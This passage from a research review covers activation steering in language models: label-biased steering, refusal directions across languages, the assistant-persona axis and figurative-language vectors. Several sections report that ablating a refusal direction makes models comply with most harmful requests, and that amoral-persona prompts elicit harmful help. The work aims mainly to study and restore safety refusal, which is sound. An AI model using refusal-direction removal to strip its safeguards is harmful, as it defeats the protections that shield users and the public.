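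They also tested the idea by adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector. On average, this changed the classifier scores of the steered texts by only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the random vectors had a length of 1, which may be short compared with the steering vector, so the result may be only weak evidence about large differences in direction.

Two-option questions make it especially easy for different vectors to look alike. The score on such a question is a single number, the difference between two logits. A small push $v$ changes it by about $g \cdot v$, where the vector $g$ records how strongly the score responds to each component of the activation. Only the part of $v$ along $g$ matters for that question. Averaged over many questions, the effect is

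$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \cdot v = \bar{g} \cdot v,$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average of the $g_i$. Two vectors have the same average effect if they agree along $\bar{g}$, whatever else they contain. Their effects on a single question can still differ, because $g_i$ differs from $\bar{g}$. This would produce the pattern that Braun found, with similar averages and different results on individual questions. The vectors might also differ much more in open-ended text, where many more word choices count.

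Cosine similarity can also mislead in the opposite way. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* studies vectors meant to make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a hint about the answer.

In this 2026 study, a vector from one dataset steered Gemma-3 12B on other datasets even though it did not resemble the vectors from those datasets, perhaps because it came from an early layer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, the vectors from different datasets were moderately similar but had no effect.

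### Steering that only favours an answer label

If a test has fixed answer labels, a vector can succeed by making one label more likely, without affecting the concept. For example, in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked models whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct always answered "entailment". This answer was correct when the question was whether "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong when it was whether Alice being married to Bob implies that she is married to herself.

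They computed a vector from the difference between the model's correct and incorrect cases. Since the model always gave the same answer, this was also the difference between cases labelled "entailment" and cases labelled "contradiction". Steering only on the types of question that the model got wrong raised accuracy there from 0% to 100%, which looks like better reasoning. But steering on questions that it nearly always answered correctly lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500 questions.

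Two further tests support their explanation. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the label's logit gave the same accuracy as steering. The stronger evidence is that the vector had its full effect when they added it only at the final label token, and no effect when they added it only while the model was writing its reasoning.

The damage may depend on the steering strength. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without harming the other answers. But their table shows 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used in the main test. If the table is right, the model did distinguish the two kinds of question, and a moderate bias towards "contradiction" corrected its threshold, although this would still be a change to the label.

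The problem is probably worst in late layers, where a vector can act on the logits almost directly. Yuan and Vlachos steered at layer 13 of 16. Nadaf's vectors, by contrast, worked best in early layers. When he converted them directly into token scores, on average fewer than 4% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers, so the vectors do not seem to work by promoting particular answers.

Randomising the answer letters still leaves some of this bias in the vector. With 250 examples, the remaining bias is typically about 6% of the full difference between the "A" and "B" activations. If that difference is ten times as long as the one due to the trait, the remaining bias is more than half as long as the trait difference. Including each question with its answers in both orders avoids this, because it leaves only the part of the vector that doesn't depend on their order.

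Yuan and Vlachos recommend testing a vector on questions that the model already gets right, checking how often it gives each label, and comparing steering with simply changing the label's logit. For changes of format, one should also remap the labels after computing the vector, as Shih and colleagues did, to see whether the effect follows the answer or stays with the old label. Tan and colleagues found that steering often works better for one letter than the other, which suggests that the effect of many vectors would partly follow the answer and partly stay with the label.

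## Refusal directions across languages

Researchers have compared steering across languages most thoroughly for refusal. A model should refuse a dangerous request in any language, and a classifier can usually tell whether it did. Wang and colleagues built the PolyRefuse dataset for this comparison. It contains harmful requests from three English safety benchmarks and harmless everyday instructions, with both sets in 14 languages, including German, Chinese, Thai, Arabic and Yoruba.

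### One direction for most of 14 languages

To compute a refusal direction for a language, they first dropped the harmful requests that the model seemed unlikely to refuse. They then took the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at each template token after the user's message, and kept the vector with the largest effect on refusal. They tested on 572 harmful requests per language, translated the answers into English, and had the WildGuard classifier judge whether the model had complied.

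Without steering, the models complied with these shares of the harmful requests:

| Model | English | German | Thai | Japanese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, and they class only Yoruba as misaligned. The safety-aligned label seems generous because they highlight compliance above 10% as a concern, and Qwen exceeds that level in ten of the 14 languages. Those ten include German, Chinese and Thai, which they use as examples of safety-aligned languages.

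Wang and colleagues found consistently high cosine similarities between the directions from different languages at the layer and token from which each direction came. In Llama, the similarities peaked around layer 12. This is close to a direct test of whether $Av = v$, except that cosine similarity ignores differences in length. They drew each language's sample separately, so the English and German requests may not be translations of one another. The high values are more convincing for this reason, since separate samples should, if anything, lower the cosines.

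The effects on behaviour agreed with the geometry. Removing a refusal direction extracted from English, German, Chinese or Thai made the models comply with most harmful requests in every language. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025) found strong transfer between English and Chinese even in a model that fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

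*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered a Llama model's Spanish refusal towards English, and the model still refused, but in English. The paper concludes that safety training in one language inherently generalises to others. A Spanish example isn't enough to support that conclusion, since models already refuse well in Spanish, and the Yoruba results contradict it.

### Adding the English direction

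Adding the refusal direction is the useful intervention for a developer who wants a model to be safe in every language. When Wang and colleagues added directions from English, German and Thai, compliance fell to nearly zero in most languages, with Yoruba the exception. In Gemma-2-9B, the English direction lowered compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%, compared with 0% in most other languages.

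They suggest that it is hard to induce refusal in a language where the model lacks a concept of safety alignment. However, Gemma refused about four in ten harmful requests in Yoruba without steering, so it had learned at least some refusal in that language.

Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the dataset, meaning one with little text and few tools for training models. Ivanova (2026) therefore added three more in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language with about a million native speakers in Russia, and Tajik is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three, machine-translated the requests and checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, a check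 that was weakest for Bashkir.

The table shows compliance before and after adding the English direction, with two ways of comparing the effects.

| Language and model | Before | After | Share of compliance removed | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian, Qwen2.5-14B | 24% | 1% | 96% | 3.4 |
| Bashkir, Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 41% | 53% | 2.4 |
| Tajik, Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 43% | 53% | 2.7 |
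| Yoruba, Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 28% | 52% | 1.3 |

Compliance fell most in Tajik, by 49 percentage points, but Ivanova describes the effect as weakest there. Tajik started with the highest compliance of the four languages and also ended with the highest. The three languages in Qwen look more alike in log-odds than in final percentages. If the vector had lowered the log-odds in Bashkir by 3.4, as it did in Belarusian, compliance would still have been 19%. So part of Bashkir's remaining 41% comes from its starting point, and part from a weaker response to the vector. These log-odds are only a rough guide because they come from averages over many requests and a rounded figure of 1%.

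### A shared direction without clear separation

Wang and colleagues argue that models can refuse less in some languages, even if the refusal direction is the same in all of them, because they are worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in those languages. In English, the activations for the two kinds of request form clearly separate clusters. In other languages the clusters are closer together, and the harmful requests that the models answered lie between them.

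They measured this with the silhouette score. For each activation, let $a$ be its average distance to others in the same cluster and $b$ its average distance to those in the other cluster. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

which is near 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. The average scores were as follows:

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
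|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English always scores highest, as Wang and colleagues expected. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba scores higher than German, even though Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful requests in Yoruba forming a compact cluster, which raises the score despite poor separation. If so, the score doesn't explain the high compliance in Yoruba, which is the result that most needs explaining.

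Poor separation between harmful and harmless requests is not the only thing that can go wrong. Suppose a model refuses when an activation extends more than 2 units along the refusal direction, and requests of each kind are spread evenly over a range of 1 unit.

| Case | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Refused without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5 to 1.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | All harmful, no harmless |
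| Shifted | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | None |
| Squeezed | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.9 to 1.9 | None |

The refusal direction is the same in all three cases. In the shifted case, the clusters are as far apart as in English, and adding 2 units restores the English behaviour exactly. In the squeezed case, making the model refuse every harmful request requires adding 1.1 units, which also makes it refuse 60% of the harmless ones.

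The silhouette score compares requests only within one language, so it can detect squeezing but not a shift. Yoruba's fairly high scores in Llama and Qwen would make sense if its clusters were mostly shifted rather than squeezed, but the score uses every dimension of the activation, not just the refusal direction.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, give more direct evidence. They took a harmfulness direction from high-resource languages and measured how far requests in other languages extend along it. Across three models and 23 languages, the direction separated harmful from harmless requests nearly as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, although the scores were sometimes weaker or shifted. They argue that these models often represent a request as harmful but fail to act on that information.

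This also explains why Aziz and colleagues found that AdaSteer and CAST, two methods that adjust the steering to each request, transferred poorly to low-resource languages. When scores shift between languages, a threshold set in English can be wrong for another language. Their own method uses a learned classifier to guide the steering, and they recommend calibrating it on a small amount of data in the target language. In most combinations of model and language, this improved refusal of harmful requests while preserving normal answers better than the adapted methods did.

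### Correcting for languages that start near the ceiling

Wang and colleagues took their non-English directions from languages in which the models mostly refuse. Ivanova also took directions from languages in which the model mostly complies, and tested them only by removal. The effect of removal is hard to measure when the model already complies. In Tajik, Qwen complied with 92% of harmful requests before any intervention, so 92% compliance afterwards is no change, even though it looks like a successful removal.

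Ivanova therefore divides the change by the largest increase that was possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{base}}$ is compliance without steering and $c_{\text{post}}$ is compliance after removal. A value of 1 means no refusals are left, and 0 means removal had no effect. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%, which is only 7 points but 89% of the possible increase.

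| Source of the direction | Effect in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English and Belarusian directions have large effects in almost every language. The Bashkir and Tajik directions don't increase compliance even in their own languages. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to change refusal reliably in any language. This is a fair warning against using them, but the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%, so it must contain some of the refusal direction.

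The correction makes the estimates less precise, because when only 8% of requests are left to change, a small error in compliance becomes a large error in the normalised effect. The 95% confidence interval for compliance in Tajik after removing the Tajik direction is 89.9% to 94.1%, which puts the normalised effect anywhere between −0.26 and 0.26, even if the baseline is exact. By the same calculation, the effect of the Belarusian direction in Bashkir could be zero. The correction also makes falls in compliance look larger than they are. The −1.30, for example, represents a fall from 88% to 72%.

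### Why transfer runs one way

In Qwen, the English refusal direction works on Bashkir prompts, but the Bashkir direction has no effect on English prompts. Cosine similarity can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in either order. The cosine between the two directions was about −0.01 at the layer the English direction came from.

A likely explanation is that computing a direction in a language requires more than using one there. The difference in means contains refusal only to the extent that the model responds differently to harmful and harmless requests in that language. A direction computed in another language can work as long as the later layers respond to it.

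Suppose that the average difference between harmful and harmless requests contains a refusal part of length 1 in English and 0.1 in Bashkir, plus an unrelated part of length 0.5 in both languages, which might reflect the topics of the requests or the quality of the translation. The English vector then has a cosine of 0.89 with the true refusal direction, and the Bashkir vector has a cosine of 0.20. If an activation points along the refusal direction, removing its component along the English vector would reduce its refusal part by 80% in either language, while using the Bashkir vector would reduce it by only 4%.

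The silhouette scores in Ivanova's experiment fit this account. They were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. The way the vectors are built may add to the problem, because it drops harmful requests that the model seems unlikely to refuse. In a language where the model complies with nine requests in ten, the few that remain are probably unusual.

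The layer may also matter. The English and Belarusian directions came from layer 30, but the Bashkir vectors most resembled the English ones at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik vectors did so at around layers 20 to 25. Comparing two languages at a single layer can therefore miss a direction that they share at different layers. Another experiment would be needed to test whether Bashkir and Tajik vectors from better-chosen layers steer well.

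### Directions in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Its data have an advantage over PolyRefuse because native speakers corrected the machine translations. The same speakers then wrote a second version of each harmful request, changing idioms and references to fit the local culture but keeping the harmful intent.

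They computed the difference in means between harmful and safe requests in each language and measured how much of the English vector $r_{\text{en}}$ it contained:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{lang}}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%.$$

This measure falls if the new vector points elsewhere or if it is short. These are the results for the literal translations at layer 16:

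| Language | Mistral: cosine, retained | Llama: cosine, retained | Qwen2.5: cosine, retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.07, 2% | −0.15, −7% | −0.04, −1% |
| Hausa | −0.02, −1% | −0.03, −2% | 0.03, 1% |
| Swahili | −0.15, −7% | 0.46, 27% | −0.02, −1% |
| Twi | 0.08, 4% | 0.12, 6% | 0.14, 9% |

Swahili in Llama is the only case where the refusal vector keeps much of the English direction, and even there it is shorter than the English vector and rotated away from it. Native speakers who read samples of the outputs also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili.

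The literal and localised versions gave almost the same vector within each language, with cosines from 0.95 to 0.996. This suggests that rewording a request for a local audience matters far less than changing the language. However, both vectors subtract the same average over safe requests, so anything that sets those safe requests apart from all the harmful ones appears in both vectors and raises the cosine.

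Oppong and colleagues take the results as evidence against a universal, language-independent representation of harm. The models they tested have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none had specific safety training in these languages. When answering in them, the models often repeated themselves, switched language or, in Amharic, produced corrupted script. A vector computed from Amharic requests that a model barely understands may reflect its grasp of the language more than its refusal behavior. Poor language ability can't fully explain the results, though, since in one example Mistral gave a fluent and compliant answer to a harmful request in Swahili.

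The experiment involved no steering. This matters because Ivanova found that the English direction had a normalised effect of 0.81 in Bashkir, even though the Bashkir vector was nearly perpendicular to it.

### When steering also blocks harmless requests

Steering that makes a model refuse every request would lower harmful compliance to zero in every language. The compliance figures for harmful requests therefore don't show whether the English refusal direction restores the model's ability to refuse selectively or makes it refuse everything.

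Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tested both kinds of request in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Igala (a Nigerian language with about two million speakers), Swahili and Arabic. The intervention sets a minimum for the component along the English refusal direction $v$, scaled to length 1:

$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \alpha - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Any activation whose component along $v$ is below $\alpha$ has that component raised to $\alpha$, and all other activations stay unchanged. This compensates for a shift between languages without requiring the shift to be measured. But if harmful and harmless requests both start below $\alpha$, they end up with the same component along $v$, so later layers have to distinguish them using other information.

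In Llama-3-8B, they apparently couldn't. The intervention produced many refusals of harmful requests, but the model also refused 96% to 100% of harmless ones. Mistral-7B did much better in Igala, where the refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 75 percentage points while the model refused only 6% of harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the results at the highest setting depended on the language:

| Language | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Harmless requests refused, after |
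|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2% → 51% | 6% |
| Igbo | 22% → 60% | 10% |
| Yoruba | 1% → 36% | 24% |
| Hausa | 4% → 55% | 50% |
| Swahili | 2% → 13% | 12% |
| Arabic | 11% → 1% | 0% |

In Igala, steering restored a good deal of selective refusal. In Hausa and Swahili, Qwen refused harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. According to the abstract, the damage to harmless requests in Mistral and Qwen is below 8%, but it exceeds 8% in four of the six languages in this table.

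Llama-3.1-70B showed the largest gains, of 96 to 100 percentage points in the four Nigerian languages. Faruna did not measure how often it refused harmless requests, and in Yoruba and Igala the model's word probabilities changed by more than the study's limit. A manual check of 128 outputs found that most apparent refusals by the smaller models were remarks about not understanding the language, so their gains are upper bounds. Some of the figures for Llama-3-8B also can't be right. In Igbo, it reportedly refused 30% of harmful requests before steering and gained 80 points, which would add up to 110%.

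Faruna attributes the failure in Arabic to geometry, since the English direction lowered the refusal rate there. However, Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions were highly similar across their languages, including Arabic, and named only Yoruba as an exception when they added the vectors. The two studies also report very different results for the unsteered model. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 16% of harmful requests in Arabic in Wang and colleagues' test, but refused only 11% in Faruna's. The prompts differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that refusals were counted differently. Until the gap is explained, the Arabic result is weak evidence that the direction itself fails.

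*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a more selective effect in Indic languages, using a model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Adding a direction for harmfulness at layer 10 restored refusal for 65% of the harmful requests that the model had answered, while the model refused only 4% of harmless ones. A random vector of the same length restored refusal for about 13%. Adding the harmfulness direction restored refusal for 93% at layer 8 and 29% at layer 14. A refusal direction taken from the position where the answer begins changed at most one case in five.

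This suggests that in some models it is better to add the direction for recognising harm, at an early layer, so that the model's later layers still determine whether it refuses. Wang and colleagues note the same distinction, since their vector comes from the stage that triggers a refusal, after the model has recognised harm.

### Universal or graded?

Wang and colleagues claim that the refusal direction is universal across safety-aligned languages. Ivanova calls transfer graded, with Belarusian between English and the two languages in which the model hardly ever refuses. In both studies, an English vector affects refusal in every language tested, so the disagreement is smaller than the words "universal" and "graded" suggest.

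"Graded" is the better description of the vectors themselves. The condition $Av = v$ seems to hold approximately for German or Belarusian and fails for Bashkir. The restriction to safety-aligned languages also makes universality easier to confirm, because it excludes the languages where the claim is most likely to fail. A refusal direction computed from examples in a language can only be as good as the model's refusals in that language. Where the model rarely refuses, the English vector is the sensible default to add, but its strength needs tuning in the target language on both harmless and harmful requests.

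It is less certain what the gradient measures. Ivanova's evidence comes from five languages in one model, and the languages with the most compliance also tend to have the least training data and the least reliable translations. Training data alone may not explain the gradient, since Belarusian and Thai fall into the same resource class in the scheme Ivanova uses. A cleaner test would be to train one model to refuse harmful requests in Bashkir and then recompute the Bashkir direction from the same prompts. If the Bashkir direction moved towards the English one, the earlier mismatch would have come from the model's failure to refuse rather than from poor translations or a poor grasp of Bashkir.

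## Assistant persona and other traits across languages

Refusal may be an unusually easy case, because developers deliberately train models to refuse, and Wang and colleagues found a shared direction mainly in languages where that training works. A trait that depends more on culture, or that developers train less directly, could have a different direction in every language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) tested this for the assistant persona, the helpful character a chat model adopts by default.

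### The assistant axis in 31 languages

The assistant axis is a model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation when it plays a role. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) introduced it and studied only English. Yoo and colleagues repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. They asked the model 50 questions, such as how to achieve world peace, both without a system prompt and with system prompts that each assigned it a role. There were 30 roles, including an alien, a doctor and a hacker. A judge model scored how fully each answer stayed in character, and only answers with the top score counted towards the role-play average.

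Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish across the 30 other languages, with a mean of 0.743. The axes still have a good deal in common. When the researchers approximated each axis by directions that make the model more likely to write particular words, the method picked "recommendations" or "policies" first in 26 of the 31 languages.

### Repeat runs as a yardstick

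A cosine of 0.743 is better compared with the cosine between axes from two runs in the same language than with 1, because even those axes aren't identical. Two independent English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886.

They also show how much of a mismatch noise could explain. Suppose each run gives the true axis plus random noise that is perpendicular to everything else. If repeat runs have a cosine of $r_1$ in one language and $r_2$ in another, and the true axes have a cosine of $c$, the measured cosine is about

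$$c\,\sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

For English and Swahili, the square root is 0.93, so identical axes would have given a cosine of about 0.93. The measured cosine of 0.378 corresponds to a true value of about 0.41, which means noise explains very little of the difference.

For the mean cosine of 0.743, the formula $\sqrt{2-2c}$ gives a gap of 0.72 times the length of the push, compared with 0.25 for the two English runs. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula assumes that all axes are equally long, and they aren't.

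Repeat runs can't reveal errors that both runs share. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts, and no native speakers checked them, so a badly translated Swahili role would affect both Swahili runs in the same way. The activations also come from the model's own answers. If the model gives different advice in Swahili, or plays a hacker differently, the axis changes for reasons unrelated to how translation moves the activation for a fixed text. The Swahili axis is therefore not a clean estimate of the transported vector $Av$.

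An appendix provides another useful comparison. Yoo and colleagues built a second vector for the assistant persona in each language, using only five roles far from the assistant instead of all 30. These are the average cosines:

| Languages | Assistant axis and English assistant axis | Second vector and English second vector | The two vectors within one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.846 | 0.918 | 0.771 |
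| Medium-resource | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.737 |
| Low-resource | 0.577 | 0.713 | 0.596 |

Languages look more alike under the second method, though the order stays the same. Within a language, switching methods changed the vector's direction about as much as switching from English to that language did, so the 0.743 figure depends partly on how the persona is defined.

### Resource level and the Chinese exception

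Yoo and colleagues used each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, to estimate how much text was available in that language. Languages with a larger share had axes more similar to the English one (correlation 0.774) and longer axes (0.904). The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B, where the correlation between share and similarity was 0.482.

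Web share may not be the whole cause. Models split text in rarer languages into more tokens, and the number of tokens per character predicted similarity to English slightly better than web share did (−0.875). When the researchers put both measures in one regression, each still predicted similarity, but only web share predicted length.

Weak role-play could also shorten an axis, because failed role-play resembles the model's default state and pulls the two averages together. The model stayed fully in character in 82% of answers in high-resource languages but only 38% in low-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues recomputed every axis from all the answers, without the judge's filter, and the correlations hardly changed. This rules out the number of answers as the explanation, but not their quality.

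Chinese is an exception to this pattern. Its axis has a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language, and is the longest of all 31. A poor grasp of Chinese can't explain this, because Chinese has one of the largest shares of web text, and Qwen's Chinese developer probably trained the model on even more of it than that share suggests. The researchers suggest that the model's Chinese persona includes more rule-following, perhaps because of how Qwen models handle politically sensitive topics in Chinese. Part of their evidence is that the Chinese axis promotes the word "adherence", but sexual terms rank above it in the list of promoted words, so the list is hard to interpret.

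A Chinese vector can still work in other languages. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) extracted vectors for Chinese social values from Chinese text and applied them to test sets in five other languages. Scores for expressing those values rose in all five.

### English thresholds fail everywhere else

Lu and colleagues also proposed activation capping, which keeps a model from drifting out of its assistant persona. If an activation's component along the axis is below a minimum, capping raises it to that minimum. They set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the components they measured on a calibration set. Faruna did something similar with the refusal direction.

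Yoo and colleagues compared this English minimum with the model's average default activation in each language. The default was above the minimum in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so capping would also alter the model's ordinary, harmless answers in those languages. The change would be larger in lower-resource languages (correlation 0.831).

An offset between languages causes this kind of failure even when the axis keeps the same direction. Some of the offset may come from differences in activation length, which at layer 32 ranged from an average of 123 in Greek to 184 in Chinese. The comparison with the minimum did not correct for these differences. Whatever the source of the offset, the remedy is to set a separate minimum for each language.

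### A large angle and a small difference in behaviour

To test whether the mismatched directions matter in practice, Yoo and colleagues gave the model 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, with instructions to play an amoral character. They steered it along either the language's own axis or the English one. Without steering, the model gave clear harmful help in 51.1% of cases. Steering towards the assistant at a strength of 0.75 lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away at −0.5 raised it to 57.7%.

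Each language's own axis worked slightly better than the English axis. Steering away from the assistant persona with a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help, averaged over the strengths tested. For steering towards the persona, the difference was statistically significant only at a strength of 0.25, where it was 1.8 points.

Two points is small compared with a fall of 28, but it is about a third of the 6.6-point rise from steering away. The English axis did nearly as well at making the model safer, which is what most developers would use the axis for. The cosine between the two axes is 0.743, so a push along one moves the model about three quarters as far along the other. If the effect shrank in proportion, a 28-point fall would shrink by about seven points. The observed loss was smaller, which suggests that the part of the axis that languages share contributes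 more to the effect than its length implies. The strongest settings are the least informative here, because a hard enough push can reduce harmful help just by making the text worse.

### Metaphors and idioms

Figurative language should be a harder test, since idioms rarely translate well. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by asking them to continue plain image captions, without mentioning style. To make each steering vector, the researchers took activations on human-written examples of idiom, metaphor, irony or sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian or German, and subtracted the average activation on literal captions in the same language.

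Across 408 combinations of model, figure of speech and language pair, a vector from one language raised the share of texts in another language with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. The rise was statistically significant in 233 combinations, and six showed a significant fall. The average gain was 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm.

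Liu and colleagues then split each language's own vector in two. They averaged the vectors of the other languages, removed the part of the language's own vector that lay along this average, and steered with the average and with the remainder, both at full strength. These are the rates for Qwen3-8B:

| Language of the text | Unsteered | Own vector | Average of the other languages | Remainder of own vector |
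|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 21.9% | 29.8% | 8.6% |
| German | 7.8% | 20.2% | 27.7% | 11.4% |
| Spanish | 5.4% | 12.9% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Chinese | 14.7% | 28.0% | 28.7% | 24.2% |
| Italian | 7.6% | 23.2% | 16.7% | 19.5% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 1.5% |

In English, German and Spanish, the average of the other languages' vectors worked better than the language's own vector, and the remainder had little of the effect. In Chinese and Italian, the remainder kept much of the effect, so those vectors also contain something useful that the other languages' vectors lack. The average may have done better partly because it draws on up to five times as many examples as one language's vector, which makes it less noisy.

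It is less clear that the shared direction represents a particular figure of speech. An ironic tweet differs from an image caption in many ways besides irony. When the researchers replaced the captions with literal examples from the same sources as the figurative ones, steering still worked on average. But vectors averaged from other figures of speech also made the intended figure more frequent, so some of what the languages share may be a general push away from plain description.

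*From Stories to Features* (2026) computes each concept vector by averaging over matched pairs of stories in five languages. In Qwen, 376 of the resulting vectors promote a token in a script that none of the stories use.

### Languages that give and languages that receive

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. *Persona vectors* describes an automated way to build one from a trait's name, such as "evil", and a short description. Kim and Kang tested such vectors across languages in *Cross-lingual transfer of evil vectors is directionally asymmetric* (2026). According to a summary by Yoo and colleagues, evil vectors transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages than in the reverse direction. Ivanova found the same asymmetry for refusal.

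For figurative language, the asymmetry can reverse. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate of figurative language in other languages by 18.9 points on average, while vectors from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6. German vectors raised it in other languages by 6.7 points, and vectors from other languages raised it in German by 19.4.

Those averages exaggerate the contrast because they exclude each language as its own target. Bengali's average as a source leaves out Bengali, the least responsive target, and German's leaves out German, the most responsive. If only the target mattered, Bengali would still have averaged about 13.5 points as a source and German about 9.5, which accounts for four of the twelve points between them. The remaining eight suggest that Bengali vectors are better than German ones.

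The two patterns are compatible. Refusal vectors are weak when they come from languages in which the model rarely refuses. But a metaphor vector only requires the model to distinguish between texts that people wrote, even if it could not write a Bengali metaphor itself.

The model does need that ability in the target language. When Liu and colleagues simply asked for a figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced one 20.8% of the time and Ministral 61.1%. Vectors from other languages also worked better in Ministral, raising the Bengali rate by 4.4 to 8.7 points. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) found something similar for fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. Training on Bengali or Hindi helped other languages about as much as training on most languages did, but Bengali and Hindi gained noticeably less from training on other languages.

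### Reasoning in nine languages

Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, extended the work of Valentino and colleagues on logical arguments. They prepared everything in English and tested it on translations into nine languages, from German and Chinese to Swahili and Telugu. A probe first predicts whether the argument is valid. The method then moves the activation $h$ towards $C$, the average English activation for arguments of the predicted kind that the model judged correctly:

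$$h' = h + \alpha\,(C - h).$$

The researchers used $\alpha = 1$, which makes $h'$ equal to $C$. By this formula, steering replaces the activation completely, whatever the argument was, and in effect gives the model the probe's classification. Unlike adding one fixed vector, this tests whether the English probe works in other languages and whether the later layers treat the English average as "valid" or "invalid" in those languages.

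| Model | English, unsteered → steered | Other languages, unsteered → steered | Probe accuracy, English and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% → 97.3% | 65.3% → 83.4% | 97.3%, 87.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.7% → 89.6% | 67.4% → 82.3% | 97.4%, 91.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.0% → 92.5% | 60.1% → 71.6% | 93.2%, 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% → 87.4% | 57.6% → 77.0% | 91.7%, 82.7% |

When the probe was right, the steered models answered correctly in 97% to 100% of cases in the other languages. The later layers evidently responded to the English average as intended, and the main obstacle was the probe. Gemma's figures are not fully consistent, since its probe accuracy and its success rate when the probe was right imply an overall accuracy of at least 89%, but the reported figure is 82.3%. The overall figures are also averages, and results varied widely by language. Qwen gained 25 points in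 German but less than two in Telugu, and steering lowered Mistral's accuracy in Telugu from 58.6% to 49.6%.

Maraia and colleagues also trained maps from the activation for a concrete argument ("all flowers are plants") to the one for its abstract form ("all X are Y"). With a neural network as the map, Mistral's success rate when the probe was right fell from 92% in English to 48% in other languages, compared with a fall from 82% to 76% with a linear map. The neural network is the more flexible map and seems to have learned details of English.

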